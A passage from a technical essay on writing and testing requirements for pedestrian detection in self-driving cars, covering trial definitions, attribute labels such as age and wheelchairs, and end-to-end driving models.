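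of the time. This may be realistic for random noise. But if the detector misses a woman because it never learned to recognise her type of wheelchair, it will probably miss her in all three frames, and the vote will not help.

A requirement should therefore state what counts as one trial. For a wheelchair user, a trial could be one person's whole approach to a crossing, and it would succeed if the software detected them early enough for the car to stop. Frame-by-frame limits like those of Hawkins are still useful for developing the detector, but they cannot determine the number of trials.

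Testing all twelve cases by day and night at three distances gives 72 combinations, and 300 trials of each would make 21,600. Few teams could do this for every software version. They could test the most dangerous combinations on the road and use staged or simulated trials for others. They would then have to justify the missing evidence as a known risk, rather than let a high average score hide it.

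### Do attributes multiply without end?

Critics could object that attributes only postpone the problem. After "person", "movement" and "authority", people will want to add age, mobility aid, clothing, attention and intoxication, until the scheme is harder to use than the single label it replaced.

A team can limit the list of attributes by adding one only when it would change what the car does. Age qualifies because a child may run out suddenly, so the car should pass more slowly. A costume doesn't qualify, because the car should treat a person dressed as a dinosaur like anyone else. A walking stick probably doesn't either, since the tracker can measure how slowly the person is crossing. The team still needs test images of people in costume and people with sticks, but the detector doesn't have to label the costume or the stick.

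Attributes can also let classes share training examples. Every adult in the dataset helps a detector learn "person", which should help it find wheelchair users. The evidence for this is encouraging but modest. When Ma and colleagues trained a lidar detector to label objects at several levels, its average score over all classes rose from 39.2 to 40.4. The stroller score rose from 4.3 to 8.7, but the child score stayed at 0.1. Adding the camera detector and extra training images helped far more.

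The objection is stronger for testing. A new attribute may need little extra training data, but every combination of attributes that could cause a different failure needs its own trials. This is a good reason to keep the list of attributes short.

### Models without classes

Developers of models that turn sensor data directly into steering and braking might argue that they need no definition of a pedestrian. Such a model can learn from human drivers to slow down for a woman with a bicycle without classifying her as a pedestrian or a cyclist. It also has no explicit label that could change halfway through a crossing, which removes one of the faults that contributed to the Tempe crash.

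Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could find faulty logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification, because everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians. This is true of ordinary cases, but people disagree about borderline ones, as five annotators did over who was a child.

Developers of such a model have to choose whom to test it on and decide what counts as correct behaviour. For example, they have to decide whether the model passes a test if it stops for a mannequin beside a crossing. Si and colleagues consider measurable requirements much harder to write and check for these models than for separate components, and they limit their method to systems with a distinct detection stage.

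Requirements about the whole car's behaviour avoid some of this difficulty. A requirement such as "The car shall not enter the crossing while a person in a wheelchair is in its half of the road, whichever way the chair is facing" applies to any design, and testers can check it without seeing any labels. If the car fails, however, they may not be able to tell whether it failed to detect the person or expected them to move out of the way, and the two faults need different repairs.
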